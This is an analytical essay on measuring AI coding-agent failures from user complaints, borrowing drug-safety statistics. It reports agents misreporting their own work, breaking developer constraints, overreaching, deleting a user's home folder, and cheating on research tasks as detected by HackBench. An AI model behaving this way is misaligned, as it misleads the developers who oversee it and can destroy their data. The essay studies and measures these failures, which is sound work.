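| Forgets or repeats itself | 40 | 150 | 2.7 (1.9–3.8) |
| Careless work | 160 | 250 | 1.05 (0.8–1.3) |
| Everything else | 800 | 1,100 | |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,500 | |

Medium effort was the default throughout, so it can't explain the rise in forgetting. More users could explain more complaints of every kind, but not the larger share about forgetting. At these volumes, three days of data would be enough to raise a flag, around March 29, twelve days before the fix. About 38 of the first 375 complaints would concern forgetting, and the lower bound of the interval would be 1.7. A real flag would probably have taken longer, since people have to install the new version, return to an idle session and recognise a pattern. Engineers would have known from the flag when to look,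 but not which line of code was wrong.

The effort change would be harder to detect. If less thinking increased complaints of every type by the same proportion, every share would stay the same and every ROR would be 1. The best controls would be complaints unrelated to reasoning, such as login failures and display errors. Anthropic already knew that it had lowered the effort, but it needed to learn how much users minded.

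The third change lasted only four days and arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. An analyst could partly separate the two by counting only complaints about older models, but the change's effect was probably too small to detect. If failures rose from 45 to 48 per 100 tasks (again, invented figures), complaints about them would rise by about 7 percent, and the analyst would need more than 3,000 such complaints in each period to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

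### How overlapping changes would have blurred it

Anthropic released 17 versions of Claude Code between April 1 and April 18, so a table with one row per version would have had few complaints in each row. Some releases also caused new problems. Version 2.1.94, which restored high effort for many customers, broke access for some people using Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, and Anthropic fixed the problem the next day. A burst of complaints about access would have reduced the share of complaints about careless work, making the return to high effort look more effective than it was.

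Complaints about usage limits would have been especially hard to trace to one cause. On March 26, the day the reasoning bug appeared, Anthropic also made individual subscribers use up their session limits faster at peak hours. It expected about 7 percent of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. Team and Enterprise customers were exempt from this change, so a rise in their complaints would have been better evidence of the bug. Several developers on Hacker News blamed the much larger default context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) that some plans had received on March 13.

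The channels for feedback were also changing. In March, Anthropic added a session-quality survey that companies could show to a chosen share of their users. In early April, it fixed a bug that had let people submit survey answers by accident, so a jump in bad ratings during those weeks could have come from stray keystrokes.

Publicity could have created a false signal and weakened the real one. If news coverage had doubled the invented complaints about careless work after March 26, from 250 to 500, without the agent becoming any more careless, their ROR would have risen from 1.05 to 2.1. The ROR for forgetting would have fallen from 2.7 to 2.25, because the extra complaints would have enlarged its comparison group.

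A better comparison would be between sessions that had been idle for an hour and those that had not, because the reasoning bug affected only the idle ones. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in recently started ones, so some developers were far more exposed than others. General publicity should increase complaints about both kinds of session, but the bug should increase them only for sessions resumed after an hour. An analyst could have compared the two on the same dates and in the same version, provided each report recorded how long the session had been idle.

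Individual reports can also help test a cause, much as doctors stop a drug and see whether the symptom goes away. In reply to a post by Cherny (username bcherny), one developer said he had set effort to the maximum and had not had a terrible session since. According to Nolan, a research manager at Microsoft had also set it to the maximum and still found Claude sloppy. The effort change probably explains some of the complaints but not all.

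### Other investigations

Anthropic had already had a similar episode in 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published that September, describes three infrastructure bugs. The first began on August 5 and sent 0.8 percent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made these errors much more common, and in the worst hour they affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. After one request went to the wrong server, the same user's later requests tended to go there too, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

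Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's infrastructure change. Plotting complaints against the dates of all infrastructure changes, including routine ones, might have helped more than a better statistical formula.

The second bug sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. This is far easier to investigate than a general sense that the model has got worse, because it almost never happens otherwise and even a few reports would stand out.

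OpenAI's investigation of its coding agent, Codex, had a less tidy result. Complaints had increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported on October 31 that the team had found no single large cause, but several smaller ones:

| Complaint | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Codex had got worse in general | Slightly worse results on some older hardware |
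| Problems with compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary | Performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose |
| Answers switched language mid-sentence | A bug in how the software chose words, affecting under 0.25 percent of sessions |
| Codex deleted files and recreated them | It did this after failed edits, which was risky if something interrupted it |
| Codex had become slow | No general slowdown, but in a few sessions the model kept retrying with longer time limits |

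During the investigation, OpenAI rebuilt its /feedback command so that engineers could trace a report to the hardware that had handled the session. It wanted enough reports to spot an anomaly in any group of machines. This is close to disproportionality analysis, with machines in place of drugs. Users could also choose "good result", which gave OpenAI some reports that weren't complaints, but people who volunteer praise aren't a random sample of users either.

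The finding about speed was incomplete. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch describes a fault that had been in Codex since October 1. A security feature removed settings that some scientific and graphics software needs to find its fast libraries. When Codex started programs that relied on those settings, they fell back on slower code without an error message. In his test, a calculation took about 2.7 seconds with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it. He traced the fault partly by matching user reports to the change that introduced it. OpenAI fixed it in January 2026.

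OpenAI's measurements of its own servers could be correct and still miss a slowdown on users' machines. The fault affected only certain setups and began after the first complaints, so it can't explain all of them. But a complaint may be valid even if the vendor finds no cause for it.

Severe and unusual failures can be identified from far fewer reports. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated "a handful" of reports that its GPT-5.6 model had deleted files unexpectedly. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said this happened most often when the user had given Codex full access without its usual protections, and the model tried to change the user's home folder setting to a temporary folder but mistakenly deleted the real home folder. The reports were enough to identify dangerous conditions, but not to estimate how often users lost files.

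### Detecting a change and measuring a rate

Comparing reports about an agent with those from a few weeks earlier requires weaker assumptions than ranking its types of failure, because reporting habits that stay the same across both periods cancel out, as they could in the diuretics study. Publicity changes those habits, so reports are usually most useful early on, when there are fewest.

A fall in complaints is no easier to interpret. After April 20, complaints about Claude Code could have fallen because the fixes worked, because news coverage faded or because unhappy users left. Complaints still appeared in a later thread, *Is it just me, or has Claude Opus gotten worse recently?*, where one user dated a sharp decline in quality to late April or May, after Anthropic had fixed all three problems.

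The percentages in these investigations are the share of requests or sessions that a known fault affected. Anthropic's 16 percent, for instance, is the share of requests that went to the wrong server, and some of those may still have received good answers. Its 2026 account gives no comparable figure for any of the three changes.

Even the clean version of the invented table would not show the failure rate. If other complaints stayed constant relative to use, an ROR of 2.7 could mean that forgetting rose from 1 to 2.7 in every 1,000 turns, or from 100 to 270. Either rise would justify an urgent investigation, but a developer deciding whether to trust the agent with a long task would need to know which had occurred.

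## Ranking failure types from pushback: a worked calculation

The Claude Code example compared an agent with its own recent past, which can show that one kind of complaint has grown. To rank failure types, an analyst needs two groups with many complaints of every type. Tang and colleagues provide these groups by separating code-editor sessions from command-line sessions. Here, the command line stands in for a drug, editors for all other drugs, and the seven failure types for adverse events.

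### From shares to ratios

Tang and colleagues publish each type's share of episodes in the two settings and a total of 16,118 episodes, but not the number from each setting. That number can be worked out, because the overall share is an average of the two settings' shares, weighted by their episodes. Broken constraints make up 38.33 percent of all episodes, 49.49 percent of those on the command line and 32.26 percent of those in editors:

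command-line fraction = (38.33 − 32.26) / (49.49 − 32.26) = 0.352

The shares for faulty implementation give the same fraction. That makes about 5,680 episodes on the command line and 10,440 in editors, and the counts for broken constraints follow:

| | Broken constraint | No broken constraint | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 2,811 | 2,869 | 5,680 |
| Editors | 3,368 | 7,072 | 10,440 |

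PRR = (2,811 / 5,680) / (3,368 / 10,440) = 0.495 / 0.323 = 1.53

ROR = (2,811 / 2,869) / (3,368 / 7,072) = 0.980 / 0.476 = 2.06

The same arithmetic for all seven types gives this ranking:

| Failure type | Command-line episodes | Editor episodes | PRR | ROR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational execution error | 245 (4.3%) | 218 (2.1%) | 2.07 | 2.11 (1.76–2.54) |
| Developer constraint violation | 2,811 (49.5%) | 3,368 (32.3%) | 1.53 | 2.06 (1.93–2.20) |
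| Inaccurate self-reporting | 1,514 (26.7%) | 2,126 (20.4%) | 1.31 | 1.42 (1.32–1.53) |
| Misread developer intent | 1,381 (24.3%) | 2,964 (28.4%) | 0.86 | 0.81 (0.75–0.87) |
| Wrong project diagnosis | 528 (9.3%) | 1,334 (12.8%) | 0.73 | 0.70 (0.63–0.78) |
| Self-initiated overreach | 443 (7.8%) | 1,201 (11.5%) | 0.68 | 0.65 (0.58–0.73) |
| Faulty implementation | 482 (8.5%) | 2,390 (22.9%) | 0.37 | 0.31 (0.28–0.35) |

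Execution errors rank first even though they are the rarest type. They appear in only 2.87 percent of all episodes, and even on the command line, broken constraints outnumber them by more than eleven to one. They rank first because their share of complaints on the command line is about twice their share in editors. A team that used this ranking to decide what to fix would start with the problem its developers mention least.

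How far ahead execution errors are depends on the statistic. They clearly lead broken constraints by the PRR, but the two are almost level by the ROR, which runs well above the PRR for an event as common as a broken constraint. The flagging rules also give different results. Only execution errors pass the rule of Evans and colleagues, which requires a PRR of at least 2, while three types pass the rule that requires the lower limit of the ROR to be above 1. An observed-to-expected ratio would make execution errors look weaker still, at 1.50 (245 observed against 163 expected), because command-line episodes are 35 percent of the total.

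Broken constraints also push the other ratios down. The average episode has 1.3 labels in both settings, so if constraints account for more of those labels on the command line, the other types combined must account for fewer. One way to avoid this is to compare faulty code with a single control event. With misread intent as the control, the ROR for faulty code is (482 / 1,381) / (2,390 / 2,964), or 0.43 instead of 0.31. Faulty code is still under-represented on the command line, but roughly a quarter of the effect (on a logarithmic scale) came from the choice of comparison group.

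All seven intervals exclude 1, and Tang and colleagues report that every difference between the settings is statistically significant. With this many episodes, even small differences can reach significance. Hammad and colleagues warn that large safety databases can make erroneous conclusions look statistically significant and that researchers often fail to adjust for confounders.

### Adding a denominator

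Tang and colleagues also report the number of episodes per turn, which is 0.051 on the command line and 0.132 in editors. Multiplying each type's share by these figures gives the rate at which developers visibly objected to it. For broken constraints:

command line: 0.4949 × 0.051 = 0.025 per turn

editors: 0.3226 × 0.132 = 0.043 per turn

Broken constraints take up a much larger share of complaints on the command line, yet developers there complain about them less often per turn. The same is true of every other type:

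| Failure type | Command line, per 1,000 turns | Editors, per 1,000 turns | Ratio per turn | Ratio per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational execution error | 2.2 | 2.8 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| Developer constraint violation | 25.2 | 42.6 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 13.6 | 26.9 | 0.51 | 1.04 |
| Misread developer intent | 12.4 | 37.5 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Wrong project diagnosis | 4.7 | 16.9 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
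| Self-initiated overreach | 4.0 | 15.2 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Faulty implementation | 4.3 | 30.2 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

The calculation multiplies every PRR by the same number, 0.051 / 0.132 = 0.386, so the types stay in the same order as in the PRR ranking. Types with a PRR above 1 make up a larger share of pushback on the command line, but no type is more frequent per turn there, because that would require a PRR above 2.59 and the highest is 2.07.

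The last column of the table divides by sessions instead. The data contain 8,343 command-line sessions and 12,231 editor sessions, with 0.68 and 0.85 episodes per session respectively. By this measure, three failure types are more frequent on the command line. In the same data, command-line agents therefore appear to break more constraints when measured per complaint or per session, but not per turn.

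A per-turn figure may be a pooled rate, which is all episodes divided by all turns, or a session average, which is the mean of the sessions' individual rates. The two can differ widely. If one session has 2 turns and 1 episode, and another has 98 turns and 4 episodes, the pooled rate is 5 / 100, or 0.05, but the session average is 0.27. Only a pooled rate can properly be multiplied by a share of pooled episodes.

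The paper does not specify whether its per-turn figures are pooled rates or session averages, but they fit pooled rates well. If 5,680 episodes correspond to 0.051 per turn, the command-line sessions have about 111,000 turns, or 13 each. The same calculation gives 6.5 turns per editor session. The median lengths are 5 and 3 turns, and 5 percent of sessions run past 59 and 25 turns, so means of 13 and 6.5 are about what one would expect. The paper does give the figures in the same sentence as the median session lengths, and it tests session-level measures by comparing sessions, which might suggest averages. If they are averages, the per-turn columns are only rough, but the per-session column doesn't depend on them.

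A command-line turn may also contain more work than an editor turn. Tang and colleagues cite earlier research that describes editor use as close collaboration and command-line use as broader delegation. In Baumann and colleagues' September data, command-line agents made almost nine tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command) for each developer prompt. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, studied one project that Claude wrote entirely, in response to 678 instructions, 46 percent of which bundled two or more requests. One instruction told the agent to commit its changes once the tests passed, update a to-do list, say whether a long file needed splitting and look for other long files. These instructions came from one developer on one project, but an agent has more chances to break a constraint when given four requests at once than when given one.

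If a typical command-line turn contained 1.7 times as much work as an editor turn, developers would object to broken constraints equally often per unit of work in both settings. The ratio would have to be 1.25 for execution errors and seven for faulty code. The finding that developers complain less about faulty code on the command line is therefore the least sensitive to how one measures exposure.

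None of these figures is a failure rate, because the numerator still counts only the failures that drew an objection. Public databases of AI incidents have the same limitation. Chen, Chhun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that these databases cannot measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems and how often they report incidents. The per-turn figures account for how much people use coding agents, but not for how often they object when an agent fails.

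### How much uneven reporting it takes to change the order

To find the most common failure, an analyst might skip the ratios and rank the types by their raw share of complaints. Broken constraints then come first, with 38.33 percent of episodes, 2.15 times the 17.82 percent for faulty code. But if developers are more than 2.15 times as likely to object to a broken constraint as to faulty code, then faulty code is the more common of the two.

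Suppose developers object to 60 percent of broken constraints and 20 percent of coding errors (invented figures). The number of failures that occurred would then be:

broken constraints: 6,179 / 0.60 = about 10,300

faulty code: 2,872 / 0.20 = about 14,400

The order reverses, although every count in the data is correct. How easily this happens depends on the setting:

| Broken constraints compared with | Lead, all episodes | Lead in editors | Lead on the command line |
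|---|---|---|---|
| Misread developer intent | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Faulty implementation | 2.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| Operational execution error | 13.4 | 15.4 | 11.5 |

Each figure is also how much reporting rates would have to differ for the two types to be equally common. In editors, a 14 percent difference would bring misread intent into a tie for first place, and a 41 percent difference would do the same for faulty code. Nobody has measured reporting of these types closely enough to rule out differences that small, so the top of the editor ranking is close to uninformative. Broken constraints have a firmer lead over faulty code in the command-line data, where only a nearly sixfold difference in reporting would remove it.

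Even a lead of 11 or 15 to 1 over execution errors is uncertain. Agents correct many malformed commands themselves, so the true number of execution errors could be many times the number that drew a complaint. Mistakes that the agent fixes in two seconds may not matter, though, and it might be better to define the failure type to exclude them.

This problem affects the ROR for faulty code less, because a general reluctance to complain about small errors cancels out if it is equally strong in both settings. It is probably stronger in the editor, where small errors are easier to fix by hand. Faulty code that developers fix without complaining is missing from the editor record, so its true share of editor failures is larger than 22.9 percent, and the true ratio for the command line is even lower than 0.31.

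For example, suppose developers object to 20 percent of faulty code in editors and 40 percent on the command line, and to half of all other failures in both settings. Dividing each count by its reporting probability gives:

| | Faulty code | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | 482 / 0.40 = 1,205 | 5,198 / 0.50 = 10,396 |
| Editors | 2,390 / 0.20 = 11,950 | 8,050 / 0.50 = 16,100 |

The true ROR would be (1,205 / 10,396) / (11,950 / 16,100), or 0.16. Silent fixes in editors would have hidden half of the difference between the settings.

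A bias in the other direction is plausible. Developers who delegate a large task on the command line may never read the code, so they miss errors that an editor user would see at once. That would reduce complaints about faulty code on the command line and make the ratio too low. To explain the whole result, a command-line developer would have to be less than a third as likely as an editor user to object to faulty code, relative to other failures. This bias could explain part of the gap, but developers who don't read the code can still run the program, and broken programs draw complaints in both settings.

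### Differences in source, subject and date

The two groups differ in more than the place where developers type. In Tang and colleagues' check within SpecStory alone, which leaves 2,588 command-line sessions, broken constraints made up 44.75 percent of command-line episodes and faulty code 11.65 percent. The PRRs become:

broken constraints: 44.75 / 32.26 = 1.39, down from 1.53

faulty code: 11.65 / 22.89 = 0.51, up from 0.37

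Both ratios move toward 1, and the gap in percentage points shrinks by about a quarter in each case. That share of the apparent difference between editors and the command line came from including SWE-chat. Tang and colleagues do not give a single-source figure for execution errors, but if that PRR fell by a tenth, as the one for broken constraints did, it would drop from 2.07 to about 1.9 and no longer pass the rule of Evans and colleagues.

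Execution errors are also the type most sensitive to labelling. When Tang and colleagues recalculated their results using only the episodes the model had marked as high-confidence, every category shifted by less than one percentage point. A shift of that size hardly matters for a category with 38 percent of episodes, but execution errors are much rarer. If their command-line share fell from 4.3 to 3.5 percent and their editor share rose from 2.1 to 2.9 percent, the PRR would drop to 1.2. There is no evidence that the shares moved that far in opposite directions, but the reported check does not rule it out.

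Neither check removes confounding by the subject of the work. In the September release of SWE-chat, developers pushed back after 74 percent of prompts about interface work, compared with 45.7 percent of prompts overall, so interface work is overrepresented in any count of complaints. For example, if 40 percent of prompts concern interfaces and developers push back on 74 percent of those and 40 percent of the rest, interfaces account for 55 percent of the complaints. If developers did more of their interface work in editors, the typical failures of interface work would look like failures of editors.

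In this invented example, faulty code makes up 30 percent of complaints about interface work and 10 percent of complaints about everything else, wherever the developer is working:

| | Faulty code, command line | Faulty code, editors | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface work | 60 of 200 complaints | 210 of 700 complaints | 1.0 |
| Other work | 80 of 800 complaints | 30 of 300 complaints | 1.0 |
| Both together | 140 of 1,000 complaints | 240 of 1,000 complaints | 0.52 |

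The setting makes no difference within either subject, but the combined table shows the command line with about half the odds of faulty code. Stratification removes the error. The analyst builds a separate four-count table for each subject, in which a and b are the command-line complaints with and without faulty code, c and d are the same for editors, and n is the total. A standard formula then combines the tables:

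stratified ROR = sum of (a × d / n) / sum of (b × c / n)

= (60 × 490 / 900 + 80 × 270 / 1,100) / (140 × 210 / 900 + 720 × 30 / 1,100)

= 52.3 / 52.3 = 1

Even without knowing the topic of each of Tang and colleagues' episodes, one can work out how strong the confounding would have to be. Each setting's share of faulty code is an average over topics. For topic to explain the whole difference between the settings, some topics would need at least 2.7 times (22.89 / 8.49) the share of faulty code that others have, and developers would have to divide those topics almost completely between the two settings. If the topics differed by more, the division could be less complete. Topic could well account for some of the PRR of 0.37 for faulty code, but its effect would have to be very strong to account for all of it. A much weaker effect could account for the PRR of 1.53 for broken constraints.

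Date is a second confounder. Command-line sessions are concentrated late in the period, and the share of broken constraints rose over time in both settings, so some of the 1.53 may reflect newer models and newer habits. An analyst could stratify by month, as with subject. Drug-safety researchers do this routinely. *QT-related adverse events with ondansetron and olanzapine*, an analysis of heart-rhythm reports for two drugs given for nausea, split its reports into three calendar periods and also repeated the comparison using only reports from the United States. Tang and colleagues' check within SpecStory resembles the US-only comparison.

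Stratifying too finely leaves too little data in each group. Dividing 463 execution errors among 20 subjects, 15 months and two settings would leave fewer than one per group on average. There is a similar trade-off in drug safety. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* notes that vaccine analyses with altered comparison groups produced more false negatives. A sensible compromise would be to stratify by a few broad subjects and by quarter, and to leave execution errors out of the most finely divided tables.

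Stratification cannot remove some differences between the settings. Most editor sessions with a known agent used Cursor, and most command-line sessions used Claude Code, so the product changes along with the setting. Tang and colleagues therefore present their results as differences between deployment settings, not as effects of working in an editor or on the command line.

### Repeated episodes from the same repository

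The intervals in the ranking are also too narrow, because complaints cluster within repositories, which average about ten episodes each. Some types recur more than others. Tang and colleagues looked at consecutive sessions that both contained episodes. When the first had an execution error, the second was 4.1 times as likely to have one as such sessions are on average, compared with 1.6 times for faulty code. A wrong path or an unsuitable command shell will presumably keep causing errors until someone corrects the setup.

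So the top-ranked type has the fewest episodes and the strongest tendency to recur. If execution errors came in groups of four, each with a single cause, there would be about 116 independent problems instead of 463. The standard error would double, and the interval for the ROR would widen from 1.76–2.54 to 1.46–3.06. The groups would have to contain about 16 errors each before the interval reached 1. Repetition probably does not create the association, but because of it we cannot tell which of the top two types ranks first.

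Guessing the size of the groups is unnecessary if the analyst resamples by repository:

1. Draw 1,639 repositories at random from the list, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the episodes from every repository drawn, and count them twice if the repository was drawn twice.
3. Recalculate the ratio.
4. Repeat the first three steps a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

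Any one repository is missing from about 37 percent of the draws. If a single badly configured project had supplied 60 of the 245 command-line execution errors and no other episodes, the PRR would be around 1.6 in draws without it and around 2.5 in draws that included it twice. The resampled interval would be wide enough to cover both values, but the ordinary formula treats the 245 errors as independent, so its interval would not reflect that 60 of them came from the same project.

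Tang and colleagues have published their labels and session-level data, so other researchers should be able to do this, but they would have to decide whether to resample developers or repositories. In the September release of SWE-chat, 78 percent of the 589 users contributed more than one session. A developer who works on several projects takes the same habits to each, so if such developers are common, resampling developers would be safer than resampling repositories. The number of sessions per repository also varies widely. Leith found a median of eight in an earlier version of SWE-chat, while 17.6 percent of repositories had only one.

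Resampling works poorly when one repository dominates, because the result then depends mainly on how often the draw includes it. Calculating the ratios with and without that repository works better. In SWE-chat, the obvious repository to test this way is the one where Entire develops its logging tool. It accounts for 61 percent of the prompts about debugging version-control records, a category with the same 74 percent pushback rate as interface work. That rate may reflect one team's difficulties with the subject rather than a general difficulty for coding agents.

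### Rising shares and falling rates

Tang and colleagues found that from February 2025 to April 2026, the shares of broken constraints and inaccurate self-reporting rose, while the shares of wrong diagnosis, overreach and faulty code fell. Over the same period, the total number of episodes per turn fell by 0.000264 a day on the fitted line, or about 0.12 over the 15 months, a large drop for a rate that averaged 0.132 in editors. The rising share of broken constraints therefore doesn't by itself show that agents got worse at following instructions.

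A type's share can grow while its rate shrinks, as in this invented case:

| | Early months | Late months |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per 1,000 turns | 160 | 60 |
| Share that are broken constraints | 30% | 50% |
| Broken constraints per 1,000 turns | 48 | 30 |
| Other episodes per 1,000 turns | 112 | 30 |

Developers object to broken constraints 37 percent less often in the late months. But comparing the two periods gives a PRR of 1.67 and an ROR of 2.3. With a few hundred episodes, that is enough to flag broken constraints as a growing problem under the rule based on the lower ROR limit. The ratios can detect only that other complaints fell faster. Broken constraints would have had to make up 80 percent of complaints in the late months for the rate of objections to them to stay the same.

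Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more than obedience to a developer's constraints, since working code is easier to test for. Their trends fit that explanation, but they would also fit a change in what developers notice. Vibe coding, where the agent writes nearly all the committed code, grew from under 20 percent of SWE-chat sessions in February 2026 to over 50 percent in recent months. If developers who write less code also read less of it, complaints about faulty code could fall even if the code didn't improve, and broken constraints would then make up a larger share of complaints.

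Part of the fall in the overall rate may come from developers moving from editors to the command line, where there are fewer episodes per turn. If every developer had switched and the rate in each setting had stayed at its average, the overall rate would have dropped by 0.081. The fitted fall was larger, so the move probably doesn't explain all of it.

The same move affects the shares. Misread intent fell as a share of all episodes, although its share rose slightly in both editors and the command line, neither rise being statistically significant. The combined share could fall because more of the later episodes came from the command line, where misread intent makes up a smaller share of episodes. The share of inaccurate self-reporting rose significantly overall, but not in either setting alone. Only the share of broken constraints rose significantly in both settings, but the published trends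 do not show whether developers objected to broken constraints more or less often per turn.

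## How audits and denominators turn pushback into failure rates

To find out whether agents now break more constraints per turn, someone has to look at the turns that drew no complaint. Session logs include those turns, while drug reports have no equivalent. In the earlier model, the number of reports equals exposure times the true rate times the reporting probability, so:

true rate = reports / (exposure × reporting probability)

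A log supplies the reports and the exposure. The reporting probability has to come from a check that doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

### Active surveillance of drugs

The FDA runs a system called Sentinel alongside its database of voluntary reports. Sentinel searches insurance claims and electronic health records, which include patients whether or not anything went wrong. Insurers and health systems keep their own data, run a program that the FDA sends them, and return summary counts. The records show when each patient filled a prescription, so analysts can divide, say, the number of hospital stays for bleeding by the total time patients spent on the drug. This is called active surveillance because it doesn't depend on someone filing a report.

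The blood thinner dabigatran shows the difference this can make. After approving it in 2010, the FDA received many reports of bleeding. It then used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, an older blood thinner. In 2012 it announced that bleeding rates did not appear to be higher with dabigatran. Doctors probably reported bleeding with warfarin less often because they were used to it. A later FDA study of Medicare patients had a more mixed result, with less bleeding in the brain but more major bleeding in the gut among dabigatran users than among warfarin users.

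Sentinel also has gaps in its data. These would have made it hard to detect the itching that follows cetirizine, because people buy that drug without a prescription and may never see a doctor about an itch. Coding logs are more complete, since they record most of what the agent did, but nobody has labelled the failures in them, whereas insurance records include a doctor's diagnosis.

### Auditing a random sample

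The simplest remedy is for reviewers to read a random sample of turns, including silent ones. In this invented example, they audit 500 turns with pushback and 500 without:

| | With pushback | Without pushback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns in the log | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Turns audited | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Broken constraints found | 150 | 10 | |
| Broken constraints, estimated | 6,000 | 1,600 | 7,600 |
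| Faulty code found | 75 | 50 | |
| Faulty code, estimated | 3,000 | 8,000 | 11,000 |

Each audited turn with pushback represents 40 turns in the log, and each silent one represents 160. The estimate for a failure type is:

failures = 40 × (number found with pushback) + 160 × (number found without)

Suppose the developer objected to every failure found in a pushback turn. A real reviewer would have to check this, because a developer who complains about a broken constraint may have missed a bug in the same turn. The reporting probability is then 6,000 / 7,600, or 79 percent, for broken constraints and 3,000 / 11,000, or 27 percent, for faulty code. Developers objected to twice as many broken constraints as faulty-code failures, roughly the ratio in Tang and colleagues' data, even though faulty code was more common.

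A thousand reviews are just enough to establish that order. The 95 percent interval is about 6,300 to 8,900 for broken constraints and 8,800 to 13,200 for faulty code. Most of the uncertainty about faulty code comes from the silent turns, because each carries four times the weight of a turn with pushback. Auditing 770 silent turns and 230 with pushback would narrow the faulty-code interval by about 12 percent with the same number of reviews.

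An analyst can then apply the reporting probabilities to turns that nobody audited. If developers object to faulty code 4,000 times in a later month, the analyst would estimate 4,000 / 0.27, or about 14,800, failures. This works only while developers' habits stay the same, so a change such as automatic approval by default calls for a new audit.

Detecting rare failures takes far larger samples. If one silent turn in 1,000 contains a destructive command, 500 audited turns have a 61 percent chance of including none. Even if reviewers find none, the 80,000 turns could still contain up to about 480. Reviewers can do better by reading more of the turns that look suspicious, such as those with deletion commands, and giving each of them a smaller weight.

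An audit also finds only what the reviewers check for. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real software tasks. The agent's work passed the project maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time, but none of the subset that people reviewed was ready to merge. That model is long out of date, but auditors still face the gap between the two standards. A reviewer who counts only failed tests would find far fewer failures than one who asks whether a maintainer would accept the code.

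Tang and colleagues checked for missed pushback but not for silent failures, so the published checks of pushback data can't replace this kind of audit. An audit of SWE-chat could cover the silent turns, but only the company that runs the agent is likely to have the abandoned sessions.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Reading 100,000 turns by hand is impractical, so researchers usually have a language model judge them. The judge misses some failures and flags some good work, so the flagged share depends on its sensitivity to real failures and its specificity on good turns:

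flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

In 1978 the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction that follows from solving this for the true share, which they needed for medical screening tests:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with 80 percent sensitivity and 97 percent specificity flags 6 percent of silent turns as failures, the true share is 0.03 / 0.77, or 3.9 percent. At 95 percent specificity, it is 1.3 percent. At 93 percent, the result is negative, so either the assumed error rates are wrong or chance has distorted the sample. When failures are rare, the estimate depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, and measuring that rate to within a percentage point takes hundreds of turns that people have confirmed as good.

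The same correction applies to the 45.7 percent pushback rate from Baumann and colleagues' classifier, which was 79 percent accurate. If half the test messages were pushback, different combinations of sensitivity and specificity could produce that accuracy. The true pushback rate would be 43 percent if both were 79 percent, 32 percent if sensitivity were 85 percent and specificity 73 percent, and 53 percent if those two values were reversed. Researchers who want others to correct their figures therefore need to publish both sensitivity and specificity.

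The judge's error rates must also be the same in the test messages as in the data. A judge that can read the developer's next message will catch a larger share of the failures in turns with pushback than in silent ones, which would make silent failures look rarer than they are. Analysts can avoid this by hiding the developer's later messages from the judge. They should also measure the judge's errors separately for each agent, since *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that judges' error rates changed with the agent's version.

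Current judges still make many mistakes on long logs. HackBench, a test from Meta, measures how well models find the commands with which an agent cheated on a research task. A typical log has over a million characters and only one cheating command (杨, 2026, *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*). The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of cheating commands found with the share of flags that were right. If those two shares were equal, the model would miss about a third of the cheating commands, and about a third of its flags would be false. The share of correct flags would probably be lower in ordinary use, because all 169 logs in the test contain cheating and most real sessions presumably don't.

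### Combining two incomplete records

Analysts can also estimate a total from two incomplete lists, as ecologists do when they mark some fish, release them and count how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose pushback identifies 60 failures, an independent judge identifies 80, and 40 are on both lists. The judge found 40 of the 60 failures that developers objected to, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all failures, the total is:

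total = 60 × 80 / 40 = 120

The two lists contain 100 different failures, so an estimated 20 are on neither list. This gives a reporting probability of 60 / 120, or 50 percent, without auditing a random sample.

The weak point is the assumption that a failure is no more likely to be on one list because it is on the other. A crash is obvious to both the developer and the judge, while both may overlook a subtle error. Suppose there are really 200 failures, half of them obvious:

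| | Failures | Developer objects | Judge finds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 100 | 50 | 70 | 35 |
| Subtle | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 80 | 36 |

The formula gives 60 × 80 / 36, or 133, which is a third too low. Almost all of the overlap consists of obvious failures, so the judge appears better at finding failures overall than it is. Calculating the totals for obvious and subtle failures separately gives the right answers, 50 × 70 / 35 = 100 and 10 × 10 / 1 = 100, but the estimate for subtle failures depends on a single match. One more match by chance would have reduced it to 50.

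The total will instead be too high if developers mostly notice flaws on the screen and the judge mostly notices insecure code, because few failures will be on both lists. False alarms also inflate it. If 20 of the judge's 80 findings were mistaken and all 40 matches were real, the estimate should be 60 × 60 / 40, or 90. An analyst with only two lists can't tell from the counts which of these errors is larger, so this method is better as a check on an audit than as a replacement for one.

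### Searching logs for overstated success

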